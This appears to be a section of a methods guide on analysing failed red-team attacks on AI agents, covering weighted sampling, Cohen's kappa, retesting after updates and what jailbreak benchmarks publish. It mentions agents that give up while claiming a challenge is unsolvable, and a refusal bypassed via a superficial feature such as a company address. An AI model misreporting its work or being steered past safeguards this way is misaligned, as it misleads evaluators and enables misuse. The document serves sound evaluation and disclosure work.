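A large exercise can produce more failures than a team can read. Dubois and colleagues recommend drawing transcripts from every type of outcome, and taking extra from groups that are rare but important. This works for failed attacks if the team corrects for the extra cases afterwards. In this invented example, software has sorted 10,000 failures into four groups, and people have read 100 from each:

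| Group | Failures | Read | No safeguard involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocked the request | 6,000 | 100 | 0 |
| The model refused | 3,000 | 100 | 4 |
| The agent carried on without refusing | 900 | 100 | 60 |
| The run hit a limit or an error | 100 | 100 | 90 |

No safeguard was involved in 154 of the 400 failures they read, or 38.5%. But the sample contains far too many cases from the two small groups. Weighting each group by its real size gives:

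(6,000 × 0 + 3,000 × 0.04 + 900 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.90) ÷ 10,000 = 7.5%

Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts to cover more of them. This is sensible for a first impression, but it could easily miss the diagnostic test in the secret-key episode, which came in the fourth of ten rounds, so the team should read at least some failures from each group in full.

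Reading the records of failures can also reveal that the test itself was broken. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a benchmark for airline customer-service agents. When they removed those tasks, the average score for completing a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. A broken scenario can make an attack fail in the same way. Zhou and colleagues excluded ten invalid or incomplete attempts from their results and reported how many they excluded, which is better than counting them as failed attacks.

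### Why two people should code the causes

One person can check whether an agent opened a file. Deciding why an attack failed takes more judgement, so two people should do it separately, without seeing each other's labels or the software's. They can then calculate how far their agreement exceeds chance, using a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

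Suppose two raters read 100 failed attacks, and each decides that the model recognised the harm in 80 of them. If their labels match on 80 of the 100, the agreement is weaker than it looks, because two people who each chose that label at random 80% of the time would agree on 68 on average. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38, which is too low for anyone to rely on one rater's labels.

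In their own example, Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in a set of cybersecurity challenges. They had one researcher label the data because they considered refusals relatively objective. The four labels were no refusal, partial, indirect and critical, the last for agents that never attempted the task. Their automated classifier matched the researcher's labels 99.0% of the time. This is impressive for sorting transcripts, but the labels don't identify causes. After checking the results, the team widened "indirect refusal" to include agents that gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable. Some of those agents may have been unable to solve it, and a study of failed attacks would need to separate them from agents that refused.

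The team then tested the revised classifier against the same labelled data, so a good score could partly come from having revised it on that data. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking the final version on transcripts not used to develop it. They also advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one, which is a good reason to record the stated reason and the tested cause in separate fields.

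Raters should discuss their disagreements and improve the definitions, but they don't have to settle every case. If two explanations still fit, the entry should list both and mark the cause as unknown.

### Retesting after an update

The UK AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment because safeguards that were good enough at release can become inadequate as new jailbreaks appear. Model updates are another reason to retest. In the invented test, Attack 2 never worked on version 1 but worked three times in 20 on version 2. The developer now knows the attack can succeed, but not whether the update made the agent weaker. Even if both versions were equally vulnerable, all three successes would fall in version 2's runs about 12% of the time. To find out, the team should run the attack many more times on both versions, which is possible only if the developer has kept the old one available.

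A team that can't repeat every failed attack on a new version of a model should start with near-misses, failures of unknown cause, and incidental failures that might become successes against a more capable model. A random sample of the rest would catch unexpected changes. The team should also repeat the harmless comparison requests, in case the new version refuses more of everything. It still needs to test held-out attack families, since the developer may have trained the new version on the old attacks.

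### What to publish

MLCommons has one of the most detailed public policies on what to publish. For its jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues publish each model's overall grade and resilience gap, the scoring rules and the judges' error rates. They give results for each kind of harm and each category of attack only as averages across all the models. They withhold the attack prompts, the code, the names of the specific attacks and the details of the automated judges.

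Maple and colleagues withhold some details mainly because working attacks could help people misuse models, and because developers could train on published prompts or tune their models to score well with a known judge. They treat publication as irreversible, so they consider the worst realistic harm a detail could do rather than the typical harm. For weapons capable of mass casualties, they expect never to publish anything more specific than averages across models. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to publish results for individual models in future, because experts told them these would help organisations that respond to such abuse. They are holding those results back for now because they can't yet give margins of error that include the judges' mistakes.

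Not everyone accepts this much secrecy. Maple and colleagues note that JailbreakBench, an older benchmark, requires researchers to release their attack materials so that others can reproduce their results. Kirgis and colleagues take a middle position. They want developers to release agent logs by default, with anonymisation and restricted access where necessary. The UK AI Security Institute similarly suggests that developers share their full justification with relevant outsiders and publish a possibly redacted version.

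A reasonable rule for failed attacks would be to withhold any detail that could help someone make them succeed. Under that rule, the team could publish most of the record in aggregate: the attack families tried, the budget, the model version, what stopped the attacks, how many causes remain unknown and how well the raters agreed. It would share the prompts and full logs only with the developer and with auditors who agree to keep them confidential.

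Publishing the tested cause requires more care because of the dual-use problem. If the red team published the cause in Attack 1, attackers would learn to use a company address. The team could report publicly that the refusal depended on a superficial feature, then name the feature once the developer has fixed the problem. Waiting is less useful for open-weight models, because people can keep using the old version after a fix.

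### What outsiders can't check

Secrecy makes some results impossible to check. MLCommons, for example, doesn't publish which attacks each model resisted in its benchmark. If it did, outsiders could narrow down the explanations for the benchmark's negative resilience gaps.

Outsiders also have to trust the organisation to find its own mistakes. MLCommons noticed only after running the benchmark that it had broken its own rules by using Qwen 2.5 7B to generate an attack. It disclosed the problem and calculated that removing the attack wouldn't change the tested model's grade. An auditor with a list of the attacks and the models used to generate them could have caught this before the tests began. MLCommons keeps the complete evidence for authorised auditors and researchers, and says that a member organisation has already reviewed how it implemented the attacks. A review by someone outside the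 consortium would be more convincing.

*GreyZone* shows what readers gain from more openness. Because Zhou and colleagues published the results for every scenario, anyone can compare the memo episode with the counted runs. They also released the benchmark, so other researchers can rerun the scenario and see which result is more typical. But their tests used local copies of open-source applications, and publishing the same detail about a company's live product would carry more risk.
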